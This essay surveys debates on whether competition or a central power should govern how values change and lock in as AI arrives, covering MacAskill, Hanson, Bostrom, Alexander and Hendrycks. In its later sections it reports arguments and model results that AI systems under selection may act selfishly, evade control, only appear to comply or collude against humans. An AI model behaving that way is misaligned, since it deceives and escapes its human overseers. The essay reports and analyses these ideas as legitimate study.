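# Competition or Central Regulation: How Values Should Change and Converge in a Long-Run AI Future

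## What it means for values to drift, converge or become locked in

The values that guide a civilisation change over the centuries, and people who study the very long-run future disagree about whether anyone should try to control the change. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about this publicly in August 2022. In *What We Owe the Future*, a book about how people alive now might improve the very distant future, MacAskill warned that a single set of values, possibly a bad one, could soon take hold for as long as civilisation lasts. He favoured limits on competition between countries and cultures so that people would have time to think first. Hanson reviewed the book the day it came out, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed with most of it but opposed the limits, arguing that a body strong enough to impose them could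 itself make one set of values permanent.

### Drift, convergence and lock-in

Value drift happens when the values that guide a person, a society or an AI system change without anyone choosing it, in ways the earlier holders might reject. For example, a devout couple raise their children in the church, but as adults the children go only at Christmas, and the grandchildren do not go at all. Nobody in the family decided on this, and the couple would have been sorry to see it.

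Value convergence happens when many agents come to hold the same or similar values, whatever the cause and whether or not the values are good. Suppose four flatmates start out with different opinions about washing up, and two years later everyone in the flat thinks a full sink is a disgrace. They may have talked it over. The leaseholder may have made washing up a rule and enforced it until nobody disagreed. Or the messy ones may have grown sick of the nagging and moved out, so that only tidy people were left. The last case is selection, in which some values spread because their holders survive, grow or win more often, not because anyone judged those values better.

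Lock-in means that the values that control events stop changing for a very long time. A small example is a charitable trust whose founder reserved the money for retired lamplighters and gave the trustees no power to amend the deed. The money still goes to lamplighters after the trustees have died and the town has changed. MacAskill compares lock-in to molten glass, which someone can shape while it is hot, but which then either sets in a beautiful or deformed shape or shatters. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes the passage and says its underlying claim, that history tends to show "early plasticity, later rigidity", is contentious.

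Lock-in is hard to define. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill criticizes the obvious definition, a state that nobody can leave. A ruling group might be able to change its mind but never do so, and he counts that as a central case of lock-in. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say lock-in happens when uncertainty about the long-run outcome drops sharply, leaving a much smaller set of values that powerful actors have a real chance of ending up with. Under this definition, a society can keep changing after lock-in if it stays on one of a few paths, and no sharp line separates lock-in from the ordinary influence of the past. Hanson's review uses a stricter sense, in which the controlling values stop changing. The stricter sense is more useful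 for the argument between him and MacAskill, because the looser one would include many large historical events.

Drift, convergence and lock-in can each happen without the others, and convergence need not be on anything good. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi's main historical case is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies had more people, and they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet the early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced. Nobody chose this for humanity, and nobody could have, because Stone Age people could not coordinate across the globe. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would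 have chosen, and he leaves open whether such a future would be bad. His example concerns a way of life rather than a set of values, though the hunter-gatherers' values probably changed too.

Values can also lock in while they are still diverse. MacAskill's Forethought essay considers a future in which holding a star system is far easier than seizing one, so whoever settles a system first could keep it indefinitely. That alone would fix only who owns each system. But if rulers did not age, or if AI systems enforced a founding constitution in each territory, each territory's moral code would become permanent too, even though the codes differed from one another.

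Values can converge and later diverge. Convergence is still connected to lock-in because, as MacAskill argues in his book, a world that shared one value system would put much less pressure on that system to change. Some pressure would remain, though, so the values of a society where everyone agrees can still drift.

### Three roads to stable values

Hanson's sharpest complaint in the Overcoming Bias review is that MacAskill mixes up two very different processes under the name "lock-in". The first is a takeover, in which an undying power that never changes its mind gains control of the world and forbids deviation from its dictates. The second is decentralised competition, in which many evolving parties contend for a long time in a stable universe until the fittest values are the most common. This second process can happen without anyone intending the result or even noticing it.

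Takeover and competition are worth distinguishing because they depend on different conditions and would give different results. A takeover could preserve almost any values, including ones that would lose in a fair contest, so the result depends on who wins and what they happen to believe. It requires a ruler whose own values are stable and who can detect and stop dissent everywhere. Competition doesn't need such a ruler, but it does need a stable environment, since what counts as fit depends on conditions. Assadi explains that modern history shows so little of this kind of convergence because technology changes too fast for a practice suited to one level of technology to spread before the next level arrives. If invention slows or stops, there may again be time for such practices to spread.

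Competition between values can also end in a takeover. MacAskill fears that under a policy of leaving everything alone, the ideologies that build the greatest military powers and set out to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others.

He himself hopes for a third process, deliberation, in which people come to share values because they have argued about them and some have changed their minds. He writes that a society's higher birth rate or faster growth does not show that it is morally better. He trusts reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion, and his ideal is a "long reflection", a proposed period of safety in which humanity debates what is good before it takes irreversible steps. Because deliberation takes time, and some people may conquer or multiply while others deliberate, he also proposes limits on competition. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed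 values much so far, and so expects little of it later.

### Why AI sharpens the question

No set of values has lasted indefinitely so far, because rulers have died, their heirs have disagreed with them, and wars, plagues and inventions have upset whatever the heirs agreed on. Advanced AI might remove several of these obstacles.

This debate often concerns two kinds of software mind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do almost all human work at least as well or as cheaply as people. An emulation, also called an upload, is a hypothetical working copy of a human brain in software. Whoever controls the file of either kind of mind could copy it, alter it, and keep it running without ageing for as long as there are computers to run it.

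Copying digital minds would affect both takeovers and competition. The Forethought essay describes a scenario in which Stalin uploads himself in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would face no succession struggle and no betrayal by his officers. Copying also speeds up selection. A human population takes decades to double, while digital workers could multiply as fast as someone could supply the hardware, and employers would presumably copy the best performers.

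Alteration would likewise make both drift and lock-in possible. In Assadi's scenario of uncontrolled competition, digital minds gradually become better at their jobs, perhaps through greater focus, more joy in work, or more fear of underperforming. Each change is useful on its own, but together they could take the world somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen at the start. MacAskill imagines people editing themselves so that they never change again, as when a religious zealot chooses a certainty that no evidence could shake.

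AI could make values drift much faster than they ever have, or it could stop the drift, and Assadi allows for both. Drift could stop because an AGI need not age or die, error correction could preserve its goals in detail, and someone might reset it to an earlier state if its goals did drift. Hanson doubts that agelessness would do much to keep values stable. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software rots in practice even though it could in principle last forever.

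### How much competition, and how much regulation

There are many options between a free-for-all and a world government, and ordinary law among rivals is one of the lightest. Hanson has defended something like this in several posts. In one on Overcoming Bias, about the robots people should want, he put peace and productivity well ahead of shared values, at least while robots are not vastly more capable than humans. In another, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommended that humans and robots live intermingled and keep the peace through the same institutions. Neither proposal requires the parties to want the same things.

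The next option is the mix of markets and democratic law found in rich democracies. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want this mix to govern even a civilisation spread over many planets. Governments would tax, redistribute, make polluters pay and break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. The paper's example is a hierarchy of federations, with weaker rules at the levels that cover more territory.

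MacAskill goes a step further in his book and suggests international norms or laws, modeled on antitrust law, to stop any single country from becoming too populous. A world authority with power over who may reproduce and who may settle space would go further still. Hanson argued in *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, that even this would not end selection. If a democratic world government decided who could have descendants, the people best at influencing the government would have the most descendants. The only way out he saw was to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl.

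The far end of this range is usually called a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

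Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count the cultures and their common values together as a singleton, even if no institution ruled over them. Hanson worries about something narrower, a "central power" able to enforce limits on competition across the whole civilisation. A body with such wide reach need not intrude much on daily life. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable.

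The kind of competition matters as well as the amount. MacAskill wants less competition in population and conquest but more in ideas and ways of living. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he favours free speech, fairly free migration and perhaps charter cities, which are new settlements with their own laws. Under Assadi's definitions, a future that humanity has chosen can still include businesses competing for customers and politicians competing for votes, so long as somebody set up the contest on purpose.

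### Better by whose values

Even if we knew for certain how each option would turn out, people would still disagree about which to choose, because they judge outcomes by different standards.

The simplest standard is the values people hold now. Hanson (1997) started from it in *Evolved Preferences*, a message to a mailing list. He observed that if people like us ran a rich future civilisation, we could expect to approve of their choices, and then asked whether our descendants would want what we want. The standard is weak because every earlier generation could have used it too, and few people today would be grateful if one of them had fixed its own values for good.

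A second standard is the values we would hold after careful reflection, which MacAskill (2025) distinguishes in *Better Futures* from the values we already have. He leans towards thinking there are objective facts about what is good, but says that readers who reject this view can usually read "correct" morality as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. This standard allows for the possibility that we are badly wrong. But it is very hard to apply, because nobody yet knows what such reflection would lead to, and two people might both reflect carefully and still disagree widely.

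Another possible standard is the values that our descendants will hold. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, Stein draws the lesson that we should not press our judgments on future generations, who may disagree with us and will probably have more insight. This modesty is attractive, but nearly any future could meet the standard on its own. As the Forethought essay points out, a dictator with AGI could design citizens who sincerely endorsed him. Judged by their values, his rule would be good. The standard is useful only with some condition on how the descendants came by their values, and if that condition is that they learned more and thought harder, the standard is close to reflection.

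Goldstein and Salib instead ask which institutions best satisfy people's preferences. They conclude that even locked-in values may be compatible with the best futures we can expect, because markets can satisfy the preferences of selfish people as well as good ones. They concede that lock-in might be more worrying to someone who thinks welfare consists in pleasure, art or friendship, whether or not people want them. Readers who accept all of their economic claims could therefore still disagree about lock-in because they disagree about what welfare is.

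In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. (He revised this somewhat in *More On Evolved Values*, suggesting that the conscious mind works like a press secretary and may profess something more presentable.) He expects most people who care about the distant future to find the prospect disturbing, but he has got used to distant descendants being weird, and he thinks stopping evolution would require too great a sacrifice. Bostrom lists avoiding dystopian evolutionary outcomes among the reasons to want a singleton, and a better forecast would not fully settle his difference with Hanson.

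In August 2022, Hanson and MacAskill disagreed mostly about how likely a takeover is and what a body with the power to limit competition would go on to do with that power. Hanson gave MacAskill credit for doubting that today's popular values are the best ones, and conceded that more deliberation probably would not hurt.

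## The case for a central power that controls selection

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes the fullest argument for putting a central power in charge of selection. It begins with what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, named after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, evolution started with simple replicators and produced creatures with minds, language and reason, and cultural and technological change has since brought longer lives and greater wealth, so we can trust the process to keep leading somewhere good.

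Bostrom objects that the record may owe a great deal to luck. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any observers would still live on one of the remaining planets and would look back on unbroken progress from microbes to intelligent beings. They would see the same progress if success had been nearly certain, so we cannot tell from our existence alone which is true. He says a closer study of evolutionary history might get round this problem, but he does not attempt one.

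Bostrom gives much more space to another objection, that even a reliable past trend need not continue. The benefits of competition may depend on conditions that change. The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, credits competition with cheaper products in business and truer ideas in science, but warns that new pressures from AI could favour the least conscientious actors. Bostrom asks whether life could go on growing more complex and intelligent while everything we value disappears. He sets aside sudden disasters and futures in which life becomes simpler.

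### Two ways to lose what matters

In Bostrom's scenario of the mindless outsourcers, some people become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Later, researchers learn to isolate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that meet a common standard work together better, so the market rewards standardisation. An emulation rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually, an executive module scans its goals and makes its decisions. Some emulations go on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient, so over time they lose out.

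The result is a very productive economy that might contain nobody whose welfare matters. Most people don't believe a corporation feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and they see nothing wrong with deleting a piece of code. Bostrom says a world containing only such things would in a sense be uninhabited, however rich it was. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their lives go well.

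This scenario depends on two assumptions that nobody can yet check. The first is that minds divided into interchangeable modules would outperform whole ones. Bostrom admits that a maths module might work well only with a particular language module, so the most efficient unit could still be about the size of a human mind. But he suspects that human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy or rewire at will. The second assumption is that the new networks of modules would not be conscious. He offers no theory of consciousness to support this, and he accepts that the value of such networks would depend on what they were like.

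His second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, does not rely on the assumption about consciousness. The workers are conscious, but selection has removed whatever made their lives enjoyable. Humans joke, dance, play games and make friends because the dispositions behind these activities helped our ancestors to reproduce, but those dispositions may not help in future. The fittest life might be non-stop drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, and a worker who stopped to socialize would produce less and leave fewer copies.

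The weak point in this argument is the assumption that enjoyment reduces output. Assadi includes more joy in work among the changes that might make competing digital workers better at their jobs. If he is right, selection could increase pleasure, though perhaps only the pleasure of working.

### Why the present may be unusual

Neither scenario looks much like the last two centuries, in which average incomes have risen greatly. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited dispositions do not fit our present conditions. People evolved a desire for sex and for raising children, but not much desire for descendants as such. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

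Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stood still for long enough, people would probably evolve a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Such attitudes might spread through culture sooner. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

Biology also slows human reproduction. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around 15 years to mature, so an economy can outgrow the population. Bostrom (2009) put world population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth at about 3%, so income per head was rising by roughly 2%. Copyable minds would remove this limit. A copied emulation is an adult from the moment it starts running, and Bostrom thinks a population of them could double in days.

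Suppose, for illustration, that emulations double every month and the economy doubles every year, far faster than any economy grows today. After one year, the population has grown 4,096-fold while output has only doubled, so income per head is 1/2,048 of what it was at the start. In practice, income would stop falling earlier unless the emulations began very rich, because an emulation that can't pay for its hardware and electricity can't keep running. If average income began at 1,000 times running costs, it would fall to subsistence in about eleven months.

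The economy might also grow much faster than this, since each copy is a worker as well as a consumer, but that would only delay the problem. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, whereas a population that copies itself freely grows exponentially. A welfare programme that guaranteed every emulation an income and let them all copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

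Low income matters because it removes slack, though it would not by itself make anyone unconscious or miserable. Someone with money to spare can spend the evening on music and still survive, but someone at subsistence needs those hours to earn the rent. Hanson, who opposes a central power, expects similar pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises his 2016 book on emulations as forecasting a hyper-productive economy populated mostly by short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

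### Could play survive as a signal?

An obvious reply to Bostrom is that the present disequilibrium can't fully explain useless behaviour, because our Pleistocene ancestors had plenty of it. Biologists often explain such behaviour as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear, so it is hard to fake, and peahens have evolved to find it attractive. Wit, music and generous parties may likewise advertise a good mind or a reliable ally. If advanced minds still needed to advertise such qualities, play and art might give them an advantage.

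Bostrom doubts that we should count on this. Many displays in nature serve to win mates, and emulations could reproduce without mating. They might also have easier ways to prove their quality. A bank considering a loan already checks the applicant's account statements instead of looking for signs of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities without a display. Some extravagant displays also have no value in themselves. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth, and the macho posturing that ends in gang violence.

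He concedes that play might survive in this way. His argument requires only that we have no good reason to be confident that it will.

### Changing what is fit

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, if they stay conscious and keep up activities worth enjoying for their own sake. He would consider it a disaster if these agents survived in undiminished numbers but held an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He rejects the idea that fitter agents deserve to inherit the universe, since a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, and that would not make the outcome good.

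One remedy is to stop the rivals from ever existing, but Bostrom calls this a non-starter, except as a supplement to something else. Error-correcting codes could make random copying mistakes extremely rare, but minds also change as they grow, learn, install new abilities and exchange modules, and preventing all of that might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves many times and give up their leisure to do it, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear.

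Bostrom recommends changing the fitness function, which is the relation between an agent's traits and how successfully it multiplies. Every society already does this through its laws and customs. If a government banned the outsourcing of mental functions, it would lose the work that modules do best. Bostrom therefore prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, at rates that let those minds thrive while modules keep the tasks where they are most useful. He would leave many other agents alone. Robots that owned property but felt nothing could even make eudaemonic agents richer, if they increased total wealth by more than they kept.

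Bostrom gives several reasons why, without taxes or subsidies, private spending by people who value playful, conscious lives might not be enough to sustain them. The more productive agents might rob the others, either by force or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports a related worry from the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, that humans whose labour AI had replaced might be too weak to preserve their property rights. Values may also drift, since eudaemonic agents may change or have offspring who are different. The survival of playful, conscious lives into the distant future is also a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

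### Why a local power would not be enough

One country could adopt these taxes and subsidies on its own, but its rivals could then put everything into growth. In another illustrative case, two powers start out equally rich, but one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2.5% because it subsidises eudaemonic lives. After a thousand years, the second power holds less than 1% of their combined wealth. It has controlled selection among its own citizens but not among powers. Bostrom adds that a power that foresaw this might cut its subsidies long before any rival overtook it.

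Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because without outside competitors it could grow more slowly and not be outcompeted. It would also have to prevent internal developments from overthrowing its constitution. He suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, perhaps with an outright ban on creating the most dangerous types. For space colonies, he proposes giving settlers a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on. A singleton could also delay large-scale settlement until it had the technology to keep itself stable, though that is a demanding condition.

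Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive without a singleton. In a general war over resources, each side would probably include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning coalition. If its members could bind themselves permanently, perhaps with the help of mind-scanning, the survivors would be safe for good. But a permanent alliance that enforces laws on all its members is already a kind of singleton, and war would be a destructive and dangerous way to create one.

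Bostrom argues that if evolution leads to these scenarios by default, only a singleton can prevent the loss. He does not predict either scenario, and he says that "we have no strong reason either for or against" the assumption. He also concedes that creating a singleton might increase other risks, such as that of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he treats the choice of present policies as a separate question. He gives no probabilities that would settle the matter, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still oppose a world government because they think permanent tyranny is the more likely disaster.

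### Moloch and the natural selection of AI

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, applied the same worry to ordinary institutions as well as to future minds. He used Moloch, a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem, for what he calls multipolar traps, in which competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who do so prosper and the rest have to follow, until everyone is back in the same relative position without the thing they gave up. One of his examples is an island of rats that make art. When food runs short, a sect that drops art to spend more time foraging loses fewer members each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

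Alexander names four things that have so far kept real societies from ending up like the rats: spare resources, bodies that need rest, markets and elections that reward those who satisfy people, and governments that can enforce agreements. He thinks technology could weaken all of them. Workers who never sleep remove a physical limit, and once machines do all the work, firms no longer need to please human employees. A well-run society that walled itself off would still face competition from outside. He therefore hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligent machine with human values that could suppress competition everywhere. He acknowledges that the choice between failed coordination and tyranny is a very hard trade-off.

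Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. This is a fair reply when the problem is that people won't cooperate, because a little goodwill can get an agreement started. It works less well for Alexander's example of the rats, because selection among them requires only a difference in survival, and a generous rat that keeps painting still leaves fewer descendants.

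Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems that companies and armies might build soon. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He compares an agent told not to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so firms that use it will tend to do better.

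Hendrycks goes further than Bostrom because he thinks a bad outcome is likely by default. Lewontin's conditions don't establish this, since they show that selection will happen but not which traits it will spread. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, web browsers became faster and more secure because users dropped the bad ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly replies that developers and users select AI for usefulness, so it should turn out submissive and flattering rather than domineering. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans also control the fitness function, at least at first, because they decide which systems get computing power. Hendrycks partly anticipated this reply, noting that a system can spread by being useful but also by only appearing useful.

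His remedies include an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and humans that would act against any member trying to seize power. The coalition would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the AI members colluded against humans. He also urges countries and companies to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove competitive pressure altogether. To work everywhere, either plan would need something close to a central power.

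Biologists revived the case for control in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. Their main recommendation, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thought they overstated how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argued that regulators first need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to justify such controls.

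A central power may not be the only way to change which AI systems selection favors. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which humans do this by choosing which systems to help. Copies of an AI system share software and hardware, so a single failure can disable many of them. A lineage that serves humans grows more slowly in normal times, but it recovers better from failures if humans first restore the systems that have served them well. Over the long run, it can outgrow its selfish rivals.

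The arrangement breaks down if humans can't tell which systems have served them, or if AI systems learn to repair themselves. It also has the free-rider problem that Bostrom described, because telling good systems from bad ones takes effort, and when everyone shares the benefit equally, people who skip the work do better than those who do it. Lo and Zhao's results are also relevant to Bostrom's remedy, though they come from a model and not from observing real populations of AI systems. In the model, harsh penalties combined with imperfect inspection can favour systems that evade control or only appear to comply. Even when control produces helpful behaviour, it gradually fades once the restrictions end unless humans keep rewarding it.

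## The case for limiting competition so that people can deliberate

Bostrom's taxes and subsidies make sense only if we already know which lives are worth protecting. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord are less sure that we do. They think people today are probably wrong about some important moral questions and don't know which ones, so they want humanity to put off permanent decisions until it has had much longer to think.

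### Why wait

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), a collection of early sources on the idea, includes an interview in which MacAskill argues that we probably hold some abominable views, as Aristotle did. Aristotle was brilliant and cared a great deal about morality, but he defended slavery on the grounds that some people could not have good things in life without it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. He concludes that we shouldn't make today's Western values permanent either.

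This argument suggests that we are wrong about something, but not that we would correct it given more time. Ord is optimistic because he thinks humanity has made dramatic moral progress over the last three thousand years, even though few people had the freedom to think about such questions. But we judge this record by our own values, just as victorious Nazis would have judged theirs. So MacAskill can't rely on our approval of where we have ended up, and has to show that some ways of changing people's minds are better than others.

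The case for waiting also depends on whether we can correct a mistake once we've made it. A parliament can repeal a bad tax, but nobody could easily call back a fleet that had left to settle other stars under a bad constitution.

The longer we wait, the less of the universe we can reach, because its expansion carries some galaxies out of reach every year. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would lose us 0.0002% of what we could otherwise reach, and a delay of a million years 0.02%. If the value of the future depends on how much of the universe we can use, even a million-year delay would be worth it if it made the future more than 0.02% better on average.

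A long delay loses very few galaxies, but that calculation leaves out the risk that the waiting period collapses into war or tyranny. If that risk were, for example, 1 in 10,000 each year, the period would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A long delay therefore requires an extraordinarily stable world.

### Ord's three phases

Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, we reach "existential security", where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical essay by Felix Stocker, summarises Ord's book as saying that we have lived under constant threat of extinction since 1945 and that the risk this century is one in six. Ord also counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a world under a permanent tyrant would not be secure even if it were safe from plagues and bombs.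 The second phase is the long reflection. In the third, humanity achieves its potential, perhaps by settling other stars, if people have decided to do that.

Proposals for the length of the second phase range from centuries to about a million years. MacAskill's book mentions "many centuries". In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere "a million years or something". He compares tens of thousands of years, relative to the whole future, to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum post from July 2026, Ord said he would ideally like thousands of years. He treats millions as the upper limit, beyond which the delay would lose an appreciable fraction of the future.

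Ord wants moral views to keep changing, without interruption, through the same messy process that has changed them so far, which runs through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society rather than a committee of philosophers. He is wary of giving this process a formal structure, because a badly designed one could trap everyone. MacAskill would start with improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, more empathy and a better understanding of how the world works.

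They are less clear about whether superintelligence should come before or after the reflection. Ord says he always meant the reflection to come first, aided by safer tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers, and he thinks MacAskill did too. MacAskill's early interviews don't fit this very well. In one, he describes a society with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and in another, AI systems are already running the economy when the reflection begins. The order matters because a reflection before superintelligence requires somebody to stop people from building it.

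### What should make values spread

In the book passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, MacAskill says that one culture can gain ground on others by conquering them, attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment or having more children. None of these requires the culture to be right about anything. Suppose one country forbids its women to work or study, and partly for that reason has twice as many children as its neighbour. After a few generations, its values will be far more common, even though nobody has found a good argument for them. MacAskill therefore trusts reason, reflection and empathy instead.

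Ord makes a similar point about ideas in *The Precipice*. He writes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but that it counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate. Selection among ideas would therefore continue during a long reflection. Some ideas would still win because they were catchy or flattering, and good institutions would aim to give true ones a bigger advantage, which in Bostrom's terms means changing the fitness function for ideas.

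Still, worldly success may be some evidence that a society has got things right. A country whose people are hungry and whose trains don't run has probably got something wrong, and people who believed false things have often lost wars or money as a result. If a world authority removed the pressures of war and markets, people could adopt false beliefs because they were pleasant or good for their status, and never suffer the consequences. MacAskill can accept this, because he claims only that fertility and growth don't imply moral superiority. But it is a reason to keep ordinary economic competition going while people reflect.

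### What the institutions would do

MacAskill thinks certain forms of free speech are crucial, because better ideas can't spread if nobody is allowed to state them. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in political office.

He also wants political experiments. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) quotes his suggestion that Marxists, environmentalists and anarchists could each found a charter city, so that we could observe which arrangement works best. The article calls such ideas "extremely quixotic" and almost certainly counterproductive. A Marxist city of volunteers would only show how Marxism suits committed Marxists who can leave when they like, not how it would suit everyone else. Even so, it would probably teach us more than further argument between people who had never tried it.

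MacAskill would also prevent smaller lock-ins, which could together add up to a large one. For example, the first company to settle Mars might write a charter that later residents could never amend. The rest of humanity could keep changing its mind, but it could no longer decide the future of Mars.

His most intrusive proposal, the limit on any one country's population, is meant to prevent one culture from growing powerful enough to dominate all the others. His comparison with antitrust law is weaker than it looks, because American antitrust law allows a firm to become a monopoly by making a better product and forbids only unfair ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly. An equivalent rule for countries would ban conquest but permit births and immigration, so it would not stop the growth that worries him.

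A population limit would also interfere with free migration, which he favours partly because people's choice of where to live is some evidence of which societies are better. A country attractive enough to reach the limit would have to turn people away, and we would lose this evidence when it was strongest. Population is also a poor measure of power. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people but by far the largest military budget, and once countries can copy digital workers, a limit on the number of humans would not apply to most of the workforce.

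Crooked Timber complains that MacAskill takes no interest in the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. This is not quite fair, since the population limit is an attempt at such an institution. But the limit would not by itself keep cultures diverse, because ten countries of equal size could all hold the same values.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill acknowledges that his plan involves what he calls the "lock-in paradox": to prevent a thorough lock-in of values, we first need to lock in some institutions and ideas. Germany's constitution, written after the Nazi dictatorship, contains a small example. It forbids any amendment that would affect human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Even a unanimous parliament can't lawfully abolish elections, so later voters can still choose differently.

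MacAskill's proposals suggest which rules humanity would have to fix in a similar way. People would need a lasting right to argue against the majority and to move elsewhere. No country could be allowed to conquer the others or outgrow the limit. Nobody could be allowed to take an irreversible step, such as settling other star systems, before the reflection was over. Humanity would also need a rule for deciding when it was over, because otherwise the people running it could end it as soon as the debate was going their way.

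Fixing rules about how values may change is consistent with leaving the values themselves open, but the rules aren't neutral. Someone who believes that blasphemy endangers everyone's soul can't treat free speech as merely procedural, because guaranteeing it decides the question against them before the debate starts. MacAskill seems willing to accept this. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), another post on Crooked Timber, quotes him as saying that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The post objects that he is politically obtuse because he pays too little attention to individual conscience.

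It is harder to say who would enforce the rules. National courts can protect free speech and the right to leave, at least in countries whose governments obey their courts. A limit on conquest or population would need a coalition of states willing to punish any offender, even the strongest. The ban on irreversible steps would need the widest reach, because a single successful launch could break it. An enforcer with that much reach would start to look like the central power that Hanson fears.

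Ord similarly warns that a world government could increase the overall risk, either by making a global tyranny possible or by making bad values permanent. He prefers the fewest binding constraints that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. A strict treaty on engineered viruses would probably meet that standard, but MacAskill's population limit probably would not, because a large population does not by itself endanger anyone.

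### Stocker's objections

Stocker doubts that humanity could reach a long reflection without first making the kind of decision that the reflection is for. For example, he thinks the danger of nuclear war comes mainly from politics, so ending it might require a world government or a single state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create either one is among the biggest questions people would need to reflect on. MacAskill's hope that intellectually enhanced people might do some of the reflecting raises the same problem, because somebody would first have to decide that altering human minds was a good idea.

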